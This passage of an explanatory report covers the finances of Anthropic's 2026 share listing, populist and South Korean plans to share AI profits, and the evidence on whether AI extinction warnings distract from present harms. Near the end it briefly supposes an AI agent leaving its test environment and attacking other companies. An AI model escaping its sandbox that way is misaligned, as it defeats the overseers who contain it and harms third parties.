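| Google | About $33 billion | 13.4% | $147 billion | $121.3 billion by July 2033 |
| Amazon | About $18 billion | 14.6% | $161 billion | $110 billion by April 2036 |
| Microsoft | $5 billion pledged in 2025, plus part of the private sale | Not given | Not given | $44.9 billion by the mid-2030s |

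Google and Amazon had paper gains of roughly $260 billion. At the 3 December price, Google's holding would be worth about $216 billion and Amazon's about $237 billion. Amazon also holds notes that it could not fully convert into shares at the listing. Converting all of them would add about $128 billion at the listing price, which probably explains why the *New York Times* put Amazon's stake at more than $250 billion.

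The two companies have already booked some of this as profit. According to Lichtenberg, Amazon's accounts for January to September 2026 include $62.9 billion in gains on its stakes in private companies, most of it from Anthropic, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, has reported an unrealised gain of $117 billion on its private stake. Neither gain came from selling shares. Anyone using record profits at Amazon or Alphabet to judge how much their customers are paying for AI should subtract these gains first.

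The contracts are more certain than the share gains. Anthropic must pay the Google and Amazon minimums "regardless of actual usage", according to the prospectus. Together with Microsoft's contract, these commitments total about 17 times Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Anthropic also rents supercomputers from Elon Musk's SpaceX, which sells models that compete with Claude. The rent is $1.25 billion a month until 2029, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, citing SpaceX's listing documents.

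Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, but these give them little formal power because they carry no votes. Through a company they set up, Anthropic's seven founders hold one special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes but no right to profit. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic chooses most of the directors. So the shares don't let Amazon and Google tell Anthropic what to do, contrary to the simplest populist account, in which Big Tech controls the AI start-ups by owning them.

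The argument is more accurate about the contracts. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that when computing power is short, cloud companies might put their own needs first, or those of rival developers they have invested in. The cloud companies can also see Anthropic's prices on the platforms they run. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such deals when she led the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition regulator, told Axios that the investment stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" regulators had worried about.

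### Why critics call the finance circular

In circular finance, a supplier invests in a customer, which spends the money on what the supplier sells. In late 2025, Nvidia pledged $10 billion to Anthropic. Anthropic pays cloud companies for computing, and those companies buy Nvidia's processors. Nvidia can then report higher sales and own part of a more valuable Anthropic. Google does this more directly because it rents out its own computing. In April 2026 it committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic, $10 billion at once and the rest if Anthropic met milestones.

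Toscano, in In These Times, takes such ties as evidence that seemingly rival companies are "profoundly interlocked". Critics also complain that when a supplier funds its customers' purchases, demand may look stronger than it is, and investors who rely on those sales will overpay for the shares. Another complaint is that if one large customer fails, its suppliers lose both their sales to it and their investment in it. Anthropic has also used special purpose vehicles, separate legal entities that hold equipment and the debt on it, to keep both out of its own accounts. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell how much debt the whole arrangement involves.

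The financing is far from fully circular, though. Google and Amazon have put about $51 billion into Anthropic, while Anthropic has promised them at least $231 billion. More than three quarters of that must come from customers or new shareholders. Anthropic does have many customers. Its revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion a year later, and nobody has suggested that its suppliers bought most of that. The finance looks like a fraud only if the growth stops. If it does, the people who bought shares at $111.50 on the first morning will lose much more than Amazon, whose 1.94 billion shares cost it around $9 each even if one ignores the notes.

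### The gain to everyone else

The economist Jason Furman, who advised President Obama, estimated the wider benefit in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026). Building data centres had so far raised US gross domestic product (GDP) by about 0.3 per cent. The accompanying stock market boom, which makes shareholders feel richer and spend more, brought the total to about 0.6 per cent. The first figure is low relative to the spending because most of the money goes on imports, such as memory from Korea and processors made by TSMC in Taiwan, and GDP counts only what a country produces itself.

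The American economy produces a little over $30 trillion a year, so 0.3 per cent of that is about $100 billion. Nvidia sold more than that to data centres around the world in three months. The comparison is rough, since sales and GDP measure different things, but it supports the populist complaint that a few companies' finances have improved much more than national income has.

AI could still benefit ordinary people by making their work more productive, which would in time raise wages or lower prices. Furman calls the signs of this "debatable and not large" as of November 2026. Productivity gains from earlier technologies often arrived years after the spending on them, so this judgement is weak evidence about the 2030s.

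### American proposals

The best-known American populist case appeared a year before Anthropic's listing, in the Fox News article *AI must benefit everyone, not just a handful of billionaires* (Sanders, 2025). Sanders wrote that Elon Musk, Larry Ellison, Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI and robotics to increase their own wealth and power, and that companies would replace tens of millions of workers with machines and keep the wages as profit. He pointed to Amazon, which had laid off 27,000 people since 2022 and had more than a million robots in its warehouses.

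The article describes Amazon as "owned by" Bezos, who holds less than a tenth of it. This error matters a little because pension funds and small savers own part of the rest, so a tax on Amazon would fall on them too. The layoffs are also weak evidence for the forecast, since companies cut staff for many reasons.

*The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), a report by Sanders's Senate committee staff, set out his remedies: a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay, a "robot tax" on large companies, and rules to give workers shares in their employers and seats on company boards. These proposals target employers that use AI, so they would do more about lost jobs than about the profits of the firms that sell the technology. A robot tax, for example, would cost Amazon a good deal but Nvidia, which has few warehouses to automate, very little.

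A higher tax on company profits would raise large sums from Nvidia but nothing for now from OpenAI, which makes a loss. To share in the rising value of a company like OpenAI, a government would have to tax or own its shares.

Sam Altman proposed this in his essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021). Companies above a certain size would transfer shares worth 2.5 per cent of their market value to a national fund every year. Landowners would pay the same rate on the value of their land, and the fund would pay money to every adult citizen. At its valuation in early December 2026, Anthropic would have to transfer shares worth about $55 billion a year, more than three times its revenue in the first half of 2026. It could do so because it would pay in shares, not cash. The public would also share the losses, and its Nvidia shares would have lost a quarter of their value by 9 November.

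Owning shares would not necessarily give the public any say. Amazon and Google together own 28 per cent of Anthropic but cannot vote, and the same could be true of a national fund. Economic populists want power back as well as income, so for them this is a serious gap in Altman's plan.

In August 2025 the Trump administration took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in return for subsidies, most of which the government had already awarded. The administration wanted to support American manufacturing, and citizens receive no dividend from the stake.

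### South Korea's dispute over "excess profits"

South Korea went further than the United States in 2026, because the money had already begun to reach the state. Jung (2026), in *Should chip tax bonanza be shared with workers, society?*, reports that the government expected Samsung and SK hynix to pay around 125 trillion won ($82 billion) in corporate tax in 2027, at least 100 trillion won more than they paid in 2025. The extra revenue would come from applying the existing tax to much larger profits, so it needed no new law.

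Some of the companies' own workers also gained. After long negotiations and a strike threat, Samsung agreed to bonuses of up to 600 million won (about $400,000) per employee in its memory division. Factory cleaners and suppliers' workers got no such bonus. So the dispute was partly between workers, which a simple contrast between the people and the corporations leaves out.

Three separate ideas were in circulation by early summer:

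- **Higher pay along the supply chain.** Labour Minister Kim Young-hoon proposed "social solidarity wages", modelled on Nordic practice. Yang Kyung-soo, who leads the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions, wanted unions to bargain over the profits and to include subcontractors' workers.
- **Payments to citizens.** Kim Yong-beom, the president's chief of staff for policy, suggested in May a national dividend from the additional tax. President Lee Jae Myung told The Economist that a form of basic income could be a very useful option.
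- **A national investment fund.** Finance Minister Koo Yun-cheol wanted to save the additional tax in a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned pool of investments, and the budget ministry was working on a fund of its own.

Others asked for more. *Chipmakers face pressure to share ‘excess profits’ despite investment pledge* (Nam, 2026) describes a forum on 25 June at which Oh Jun-ho, a former leader of the Basic Income Party, proposed putting 100 trillion won a year into a fund and reinvesting the returns for the first ten years. Oh said the fund could pay every citizen more than 600,000 won after thirty years. Oh later wrote that the whole industry's profits contain "a common share" that the country and its citizens helped to create. Oh mentioned public stakes in the companies and higher taxes on the largest ones as ways to claim it. In April, Mun Geum-ju, a ruling-party member of parliament,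 had argued that farmers and fishermen deserved part of the money because the government had sacrificed their interests in trade talks with the United States and the chip industry had benefited.

The industry objected mostly on practical grounds. Samsung and SK had just promised to invest 4,755 trillion won, about $3 trillion, to support the government's plans for the regions, and an industry official told Nam that demands for more could weaken the incentive to invest. The Korea Enterprises Federation, which represents employers, told its members not to bargain over how they distribute profits. Kim Gi-seung, an economist at Pusan National University, said that under current law no third party may decide what one firm's workers should receive.

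The strongest objection was about the word "excess". In *What defines 'excess' profits and who should benefit from them* (Jung 2026), a chip industry official asks how much profit is normal and who gets to decide. The official also doubts that anyone could work out how much each supplier had contributed, from makers of key components to the firm that sold Samsung its office furniture. At a government forum on 14 July, the labour expert Jung Heung-jun pointed out that officials were simply comparing profits with the companies' own past results and had not settled whether to count operating or net profit. The chip business also goes through booms and slumps, so a company that pays out its windfall in a good year might need the money two years later. Oil refiners have kept their windfalls in earlier booms.

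These are good objections to a levy on profits or a duty to raise suppliers' pay, but they are much weaker against a fund made up of ordinary corporate tax. With such a fund, the government can compare the tax it expected with the tax it received, and nobody has to decide how much profit a chipmaker deserves.

South Korea's government chose the option that faced the least opposition. *Government eyes new fund to invest tax windfall from AI-driven chip boom* (Yi, 2026) reports that on 5 July the president's chief of staff, Kang Hoon-sik, announced plans to invest the extra tax revenue through a "future response fund". The fund would pay for three large industrial projects, one each for semiconductors, for robots and other physical uses of AI, and for data centres. It would also support housing, new businesses and jobs for people in their twenties and thirties, and measures against growing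 inequality. Because part of the windfall would go back into the industry that produced it, populists who had hoped for a dividend might call the fund a subsidy to Samsung. On wages, the labour ministry said in mid-July that it had not decided what counts as excess or how to share it.

The two sides of this dispute disagreed about who had contributed to the profits, what the law allows, and whether sharing would discourage investment. Nobody on either side argued that extinction warnings had distracted the public. People could take either side on each of these points whether they think AI may destroy humanity or find the idea absurd. The dispute also took place while the warnings were growing louder. Anthropic called for a slowdown in early June, a few days before the Korean labour minister spoke in Geneva about spreading the benefits of AI.

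Korea is a somewhat easy case, since neither of its two chipmakers had been warning about extinction and the tax windfall led the government to consider how to share the gains. American campaigners have to argue over gains that are mostly unrealized, in companies whose leaders do give such warnings. But Sanders, who believes the warnings, bases his case for sharing the gains on lost jobs and concentrated wealth, so it doesn't depend on the distraction argument either.

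## The claim that extinction warnings draw attention from present harms

Critics in the United States and Europe argue that extinction warnings distract from Big Tech's profits. They reason that people, newspapers and parliaments have limited attention, so a subject that gains attention must take it from another. South Koreans argued about their chipmakers' profits without anyone blaming extinction warnings for hiding them.

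The AI researcher Blake Richards and three colleagues described how extinction warnings could draw attention from other problems in the magazine *Noema* in July 2023. They argued that people and institutions have limited attention and that people take cues from one another about where to direct it, so public debate gathers around a few subjects at a time. They worried mainly that AI extinction would crowd out climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration. On that view, the warnings compete with all other news, so their effect on any one AI subject is hard to predict.

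### Fixed and growing attention

Whether extinction warnings reduce coverage of present harms depends on whether total coverage of AI grows. Suppose a newspaper prints 100 stories about AI in a month, 90 about present harms and 10 about extinction. After a group of executives issues a warning, it prints 40 extinction stories the next month. If the total stays at 100, stories about present harms fall to 60, but if it rises to 130, they stay at 90.

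| Invented example | Extinction stories | Present-harm stories | All AI stories | Share on present harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 10 | 90 | 100 | 90% |
| After, if the total stays fixed | 40 | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| After, if the total grows a little | 40 | 80 | 120 | 67% |
| After, if the total grows a lot | 40 | 120 | 160 | 75% |

Suppose the number of AI stories grows from 100 to 160, and the number about extinction rises from 10 to 40. Stories about present harms then increase by a third, from 90 to 120, even though their share of coverage falls from 90 to 75 per cent. With 30 more extinction stories, present harms lose stories only if the total grows by less than 30. Critics and defenders can therefore calculate correctly and still disagree about whether there is distraction, because the critics measure shares and the defenders count stories.

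The release of a popular chatbot might have raised the number of present-harm stories to 130 even if no one had issued an extinction warning, in which case the 120 in the bottom row would be a loss of ten. Comparing figures from before and after a warning therefore can't show whether it drew attention from present harms. Researchers need either an experiment or a good estimate of what would have happened without the warning.

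### Research on agendas and worry

For half a century, communication researchers have studied competition for attention under the name of agenda-setting. During the 1968 US presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most, and found that the answers closely matched the issues their news sources covered most. The theory supports one part of the critics' argument, that what editors choose to cover affects what the public considers important.

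It is less clear whether editors treat extinction and present harms as competing stories. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), which compares AI news across world regions, finds that the cautionary tone of North American coverage goes with a general preference for bad news in that region's media. An editor with that preference may be glad to run both.

Psychologists have a related idea, the "finite pool of worry": people have limited emotional resources, so worrying more about one threat makes them worry less about others. A rival idea is that worry about one threat spills over to others. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* discusses both ideas and notes that the evidence is mixed. Someone who reads that AI may kill everyone would be expected to worry less about biased hiring software if the pool is finite, and more if worry spills over.

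Researchers used the COVID-19 pandemic to test whether a new worry reduces concern about an older one, climate change. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020. They found little sign that concern about the climate had fallen, and participants rated climate change a bigger threat than COVID-19. But *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a 2025 review, lists studies in which climate worry fell during the pandemic or armed conflicts, and others in which people discussed climate change less online and paid less attention to news about it.

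These results are easier to reconcile if concern and attention are separate. A person can stop reading about a problem without thinking it any less serious. The distraction argument is mostly about attention, whereas the best experiments on it measure concern.

### The Zurich experiments

Two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran the most direct test of this claim. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and surveyed 3,000 Americans on 1 February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons on 21 May, and 4,800 Americans on 13 June.

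Each participant in a treatment group read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read only about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another only about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and another only about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ between groups in content but not in tone.

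The participants then rated extinction-type outcomes, present harms and benefits. The first study asked how capable AI was of causing them. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that this question combined likelihood and impact, so the second study asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how great its impact would be if it happened. The third study, the largest, asked all three questions.

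The table shows how much extinction headlines changed the ratings. The adjusted p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the many hypotheses tested (69 over the three studies). Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
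| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines did make people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Ratings of present harms rose slightly in most rows, though they should have fallen if people had a finite pool of worry. The exception is the second study, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower. That result just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it is the project's best evidence for distraction.

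The second study's drop in the perceived impact of present harms did not reappear in the third study, which had more participants. The third study's published figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points, so the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A large drop looks unlikely. Half of the second study's participants were British and none of the third's were, so the effect could still be confined to Britain. But chance seems the better explanation, because participants in the second study also rated present harms as more likely after reading about extinction.

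Whatever they had read, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two about equally. The article found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a slightly weaker claim than its title makes. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes made the more careful claim that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems.

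Participants in the experiments read five headlines once and answered questions straight afterwards, whereas the public has been hearing the warnings for more than three years. A small effect from one reading might fade within days, or it might build up with repeated exposure.

A more serious problem is that the questionnaire asked every participant about present harms, so everyone who finished it had to think about them. In ordinary life, distraction would keep the question from coming up at all. A voter might call biased policing software a grave problem if a researcher asked, but otherwise go years without thinking about it because no newspaper mentions it.

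Hoes and Gilardi's experiments did not involve the people who decide what newspapers print or what parliaments debate. A September 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, concludes that their work is evidence against a simple version of the distraction claim among individuals, but leaves open whether the warnings affect institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make well-documented harms less visible.

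Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who co-wrote one of the critical responses to the 2023 extinction statement, also distinguishes individual opinion from campaigners' competition to influence policy. When the Zurich study came out, he said he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He no longer saw distraction in policy either. Since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, he said, campaigners on extinction and on present harms had often benefited from each other's efforts while refusing to work together.

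### The argument in logical form

Swoboda and colleagues set out the institutional version as an argument with two premises. The first is that extinction talk has the four effects they list, on hype and investment, executives' influence, the framing of public debate, and legislation. The second is that if extinction talk has those effects, it distracts from the real harm AI causes today. The conclusion that it does distract follows from these premises, so anyone who disputes it must reject at least one, and Swoboda and colleagues reject both.

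Much of the case against the first premise consists of examples. Executives in the tobacco and energy industries also dominated policy debates, usually while playing down the dangers, so the prominence of AI executives needs no special explanation. As for framing, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased pictures from its Gemini image generator "unacceptable" in 2024, and Google took the feature offline. Whistleblowers that year accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks, which would be odd if the company wanted everyone to talk about danger. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models.

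These examples refute the claim that extinction warnings pushed present harms off the agenda, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that the warnings took some attention away from those harms. Legislators had to spend time passing the catastrophic-risk bill that Newsom vetoed. Pichai was responding to a public embarrassment, as any chief executive would. And a company can keep quiet about the faults of its own products while its leaders talk freely about the distant future, which is close to what the critics allege.

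Swoboda and colleagues dispute the second premise, arguing that attention isn't always zero-sum because extinction is a broad subject that leads people to consider many routes to disaster. They concede that work on one set of risks can take away from work on the other. For example, someone worried about present harms may want developers to clean bias and toxic language out of training data, while someone worried about extinction may think this achieves nothing. Overall, they accept that some distraction is possible in principle and in practice, but find the case for significant distraction largely unsupported.

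Some evidence on public interest and money comes from a late 2023 analysis by someone who works in AI governance and leans towards the side that fears extinction. The analysis used Google search data from January 2022 onwards to estimate how searches for 14 other topics changed when searches about extinction rose, allowing for interest in AI generally. For ten of the topics, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Searches rose for the linguist Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. They fell very slightly for "AI ethics" and by about 0.3 standard deviations, a fairly small amount, for copyright.

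Copyright is a poor measure because people look it up for many reasons unrelated to AI. The method also assumes that nothing except general interest in AI drives searches for both extinction and the other topics, which the author admits is probably false.

Funding for work on present harms does not appear to have fallen either. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, a few months after the main warnings, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. Its support for Timnit Gebru's institute rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two years. Foundations take months to decide on grants, so these may reflect thinking from before the warnings. But in November 2023 ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms.

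The clearest counterexample is Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that same month. Three of its four round tables on risk covered subjects related to extinction. A summit has a fixed number of sessions, so time given to one subject is taken from others. The organisers replied that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and job loss. Swoboda and colleagues add that climate summits don't spend their time on habitat loss. Also in the organisers' favour, Britain would probably not have held a summit without the warnings, and the hours would not have gone to discrimination.

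### What newspapers covered

If extinction warnings draw attention from present harms, the effect should be easiest to see in press coverage. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024 and used an OpenAI model to sort the negative effects of AI described in 16,312 articles. Societal risks such as job loss, economic instability and political deception appeared in 50.6 per cent of the articles, and legal and rights-related risks, chiefly privacy and discrimination, appeared in 32.9 per cent. Existential risks appeared in 7.2 per cent and environmental risks in 1.9 per cent. The categories overlap because one article can mention several risks.

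During the period that includes the 2023 letters, papers wrote about present harms far more often than about extinction. The figures for small categories are unreliable, because the model put roughly 15 per cent of a hand-checked sample into a plainly wrong category and the researchers could not include most paywalled articles. But the gap is too wide for errors on that scale to close it.

The environmental figure is the most relevant to economic populists. Existential risk got nearly four times as much coverage as water, electricity and emissions, the subjects that would bring people out to vote two years later. Distraction could explain the gap, but another, simpler explanation is that few people lived near a proposed data centre in 2023.

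Worldwide, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1 per cent of their articles and environmental risk in 0.7 per cent, compared with 6.8 and 2.4 per cent for left-leaning outlets. The same team, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, looked more closely at American outlets in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). When writing about failures of AI safety, right-leaning outlets concentrated on loss of control and extinction, while left-leaning ones concentrated on chatbots with weak safeguards. Most people who make the distraction argument write for the left, and left-leaning outlets seem to have been less distracted by extinction warnings.

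Neither study tracks coverage month by month, so neither can show whether a burst of extinction stories displaced other stories. Both samples also end almost two years before the 2026 warnings.

### Kayser-Bril's account of the officials

Nicolas Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, makes the strongest recent case that the warnings swayed governments in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026). Kayser-Bril opens with a meeting at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953, where executives of American cigarette companies discussed how to avoid regulation and decided to call for more research instead of directly disputing the scientific findings. Other industries copied this tactic. Meta and YouTube also used it in a lawsuit over addictive design, arguing that the evidence against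 their products was too weak.

Kayser-Bril argues that when AI companies announce that their products might one day end civilisation, they make today's harms look small and make themselves seem the only people able to control the technology. Kayser-Bril considers this a new method that even the nuclear industry never tried.

The comparison shows how strange the AI industry's behaviour is. The industry may have discovered a cleverer trick than others have, or some of its leaders may mean what they say. Historians know what the tobacco executives intended because lawsuits later forced the companies to release their files. No comparable files about extinction warnings have come to light. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it than that they held a secret meeting.

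For evidence on governments, he compares their earlier and more recent positions. Until a few years ago, he writes, official documents dealt with proven risks, and neither American documents from 2016 nor European Commission documents from 2021 listed societal collapse as a risk. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the extinction statement and praised voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up. A few months later, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

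The documents support only part of this account. In October 2016 the Obama White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which described machines that improve themselves beyond human control and named extinction as the worst outcome. It advised that such long-term worries should have little influence on current policy. American officials had therefore already heard of the danger, and by 2023 they gave it more weight. The account fits Europe better, because the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act was about health, safety and fundamental rights.

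Von der Leyen did repeat the statement nearly word for word in her annual address to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to *Nature*'s 2023 editorial, lists the Parliament, the White House and Downing Street among the places where extinction had come up. But Kayser-Bril describes the statement as a letter published by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who were only two of its many signatories. In the same address, von der Leyen also urged the Parliament to adopt the AI Act as soon as possible, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that her speech diverted attention from it.

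The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, mentions loss of control among the risks of the most capable models and also has rules for AI in hiring, policing and credit, so on paper officials added the new danger without dropping the old ones. The Commission made its main proposal to delay the rules on high-risk uses in November 2025, more than two years after the speech, and justified it by the need for simpler rules and more competitive companies. Companies lobbied over the Act throughout, but they could complain about its cost without invoking extinction. Kayser-Bril is right that officials' language changed quickly after May 2023. However, the order of events isn't enough to show that this change led to weaker protection.

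### The autumn of 2026 as a test

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local contests, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (Bonatesta, 2026), published by Ballotpedia, a website that tracks American elections. That September, researchers were resigning from AI companies in alarm and chief executives were calling for a slowdown. If extinction warnings drew attention from present harms, campaigns about electricity bills should have struggled that autumn.

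In the 2026 midterm elections, voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres, including five outright bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. They also defeated 13 measures that would have helped developers, including four proposals to rezone residential land in Wilmington, Ohio. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments. Voters had also favoured limits in all six contests held earlier in the year, bringing the 2026 total to 46 of 47. Some reports, including Giella's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, give 46 of 47 as the result of the midterms alone.

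Almost all the reasons voters gave for opposing data centers were present harms. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, lists water and electricity use, noise, the loss of land and pressure on local grids. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds local control and the speed of AI building. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, stresses anger over utility costs and pollution, and traces the fight to Black environmental organisers who had campaigned for years.

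Campaigns spent hundreds of millions of dollars on television advertising that featured data centres, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) lists opposition to them among the most discussed subjects of the campaign, alongside President Trump, the cost of living and corruption. It also reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost their seats had records in favour of rapid AI adoption. That figure is weak evidence that those records caused their defeats, because Republicans were losing everywhere and, as a party, support data centres much more than Democrats do.

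The ballot result of 40 out of 41 doesn't describe the country, because measures tend to reach the ballot in places where people are already angry. Few people voted, too. The populist media organisation More Perfect Union counted 265,967 votes on local restrictions, with 77 per cent in favour. *The Midterms' Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, 2026) gives inconsistent totals for the number of measures, so its percentage may be slightly off too. But polls have found similar opposition. Gallup found in the spring that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own area, nearly half of them strongly. In October, 71 per cent of Ohioans told pollsters from Bowling Green State University that they favoured a temporary ban on building more.

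The backlash also started well before September. Katzenberger (2026), in *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum*, describes a vote on 7 April in Port Washington, near Milwaukee, where residents approved restrictions by about two to one. In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centres by 10,321 votes to 1,362, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. Many people had therefore made up their minds before the September warnings. The warnings did not stop a movement that was already under way, but this does not show that such warnings never slow one down. The margins that autumn might have been wider without them.

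Many Americans evidently have both worries. Giella reports a Politico poll in which about two in three said there was at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. If that poll and Gallup's described the same public, at least 36 per cent of Americans would hold both views, since 70 and 66 add up to 136. The surveys took different samples, so this is only a rough floor, but a finite pool of worry would lead one to expect little overlap. Spillover would explain the pattern better, and so would the likelihood that people who distrust AI companies distrust them about everything. Bernie Sanders cited both the data-centre votes and the danger to humanity in the Senate speech that Giella covers.

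The 41 contests were about land, water, electricity and public money, so their results do not show how much attention biased policing software or badly paid content moderators received. The people who suffer those harms can seldom win a local referendum, and they could have lost attention to extinction warnings, or to data centres, without any effect on election results.

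## The claim that extinction warnings help sell AI

Some critics regard extinction warnings as a form of advertising for AI firms. Saying that a product might end the world implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, and investors and customers pay for powerful products. The warnings could therefore make money for the firms even if they drew no attention away from present harms.

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, summarises the idea before attacking it: a system clever enough to kill everyone must be clever enough to do your office work. This inference should impress investors more than customers. Someone who buys shares in a start-up can lose only what they paid but may gain many times that, so even a tiny chance of an enormous gain can justify a high price. A 2 per cent chance that a company will one day be worth $20 trillion is worth $400 billion.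 A business that wants software to process invoices gets nothing from that chance, and cares more about whether the software processes them correctly.

*AI Companies Spent Three Years Selling Fear* (2026), an article on the marketing website The State of AI, uses the term "apocalypse premium" for the extra money and attention a company attracts by seeming dangerous instead of merely useful. The article doesn't measure this premium.

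Warnings of danger don't usually sell things. In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport calls such warnings from AI companies "doom trolling". He asks readers to imagine Ford publishing a glossy paper to announce that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. Ford would sell fewer trucks, because catching fire doesn't make a truck better at carrying things. So a frightening claim can help sales only if the same ability makes the product both dangerous and useful.

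Hacking fits that description because a model that can break into a network can also find the holes for the people defending it. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in early September that cybersecurity would probably be AI's next big use, because faster attacks make companies want AI tools for defence, according to *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news service Yicai (第一财经). Loss of control fits it poorly, since no customer wants an AI agent that leaves its test environment and attacks other companies.

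Warnings about jobs make a more direct sales pitch than either, because an employer who hears that software can replace staff will think of the wage bill. In April, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) called fear "the ultimate sales pitch" in *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, but thought that extinction talk had already gone out of fashion and that executives had moved on to job losses. Extinction talk returned in September. If Olson was right about the spring, it was fairly quiet during a half-year in which Anthropic's revenue was 14 times what it had been a year earlier, so sales evidently didn't depend on a steady supply of extinction warnings.

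### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science and technology studies at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong: Notes on Criticism and Technology Hype*. Vinsel defined it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". The essay mostly discussed outsiders, such as academics and journalists, who accept a company's boasts as fact and then call the result a nightmare. For instance, a critic who says that a social network can control its users' minds is repeating what the network's salespeople would like advertisers to believe. *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a Vice podcast episode about the essay, applied the word to fears about AI.

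Richard Seymour's essay in Jacobin applies the claim to warnings from AI companies' own employees. Seymour asks why a senior Anthropic employee such as Evan Hubinger would say, apparently with official approval, that the company's product could kill everybody. According to the magazine's summary of his answer, such people mean that their own work is supremely important and needs investment on an unprecedented scale.

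Seymour explains how the frightening and hopeful stories about AI support each other. Enthusiasts look forward to a "singularity", when AI becomes better than people at almost every intellectual task and then improves itself faster than anyone can follow. The fear of a malevolent superintelligence rests on the same prediction but assumes a bad outcome. Anyone convinced by the warning has therefore accepted the part of the sales pitch that matters to investors, which is that AI will become that capable.

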